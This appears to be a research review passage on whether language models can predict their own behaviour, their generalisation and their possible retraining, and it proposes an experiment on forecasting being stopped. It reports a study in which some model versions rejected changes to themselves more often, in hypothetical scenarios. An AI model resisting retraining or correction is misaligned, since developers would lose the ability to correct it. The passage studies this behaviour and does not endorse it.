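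Training a model to predict its own behaviour can also change that behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) trained models to predict their own tendency to agree with what people say. All of them improved a great deal, but the training also altered how often they agreed, so a model could correctly predict how it behaved before training and still be wrong about how it behaved afterwards. On another test, the trained models behaved more like other models than before, so a method that predicted the average behaviour of all the models, without consulting the one in question, also became more accurate. Some of the apparent gain in self-knowledge therefore came from the models becoming more typical.

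*Alignment Forecasting* (2026) comes closer to the question of retraining. Its forecasters read about a training dataset and estimate the probability that training on it will make a particular model misbehave. In one version, the forecaster is the model itself, which might know something about how its weights would change. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes a similar attempt, which its researchers have not tested on cases that are hard to predict. In both, the researchers have already chosen the training, so the model does not have to predict whether it will happen.

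*The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (2026) reports evidence that models can have a stake in the answer. The researchers made 30 versions of existing models by training them on statements about what they were. Some versions then rejected changes to themselves more often than the originals did, even though the statements contained no goals or preferences. The models were choosing between options in hypothetical scenarios, so the results don't show what they would do about a real retraining. But they suggest that a developer can't assume a model meets the no-stakes condition when it forecasts its own replacement.

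A researcher could test this directly and fairly cheaply by starting 1,000 small training runs from the same model, telling each copy that it has a 20% chance of being stopped that week, and asking for a forecast. In half the runs, the researcher would apply scores only to copies that continue. In the other half, they would also store the stopped copies, apply their scores and restart them. Over many weeks, forecasts in the first half should drift towards zero, while those in the second should stay near 20%. If forecasts in the first half fell as soon as the researcher explained the scoring, before applying any scores, that would be evidence that the model was planning for reward.
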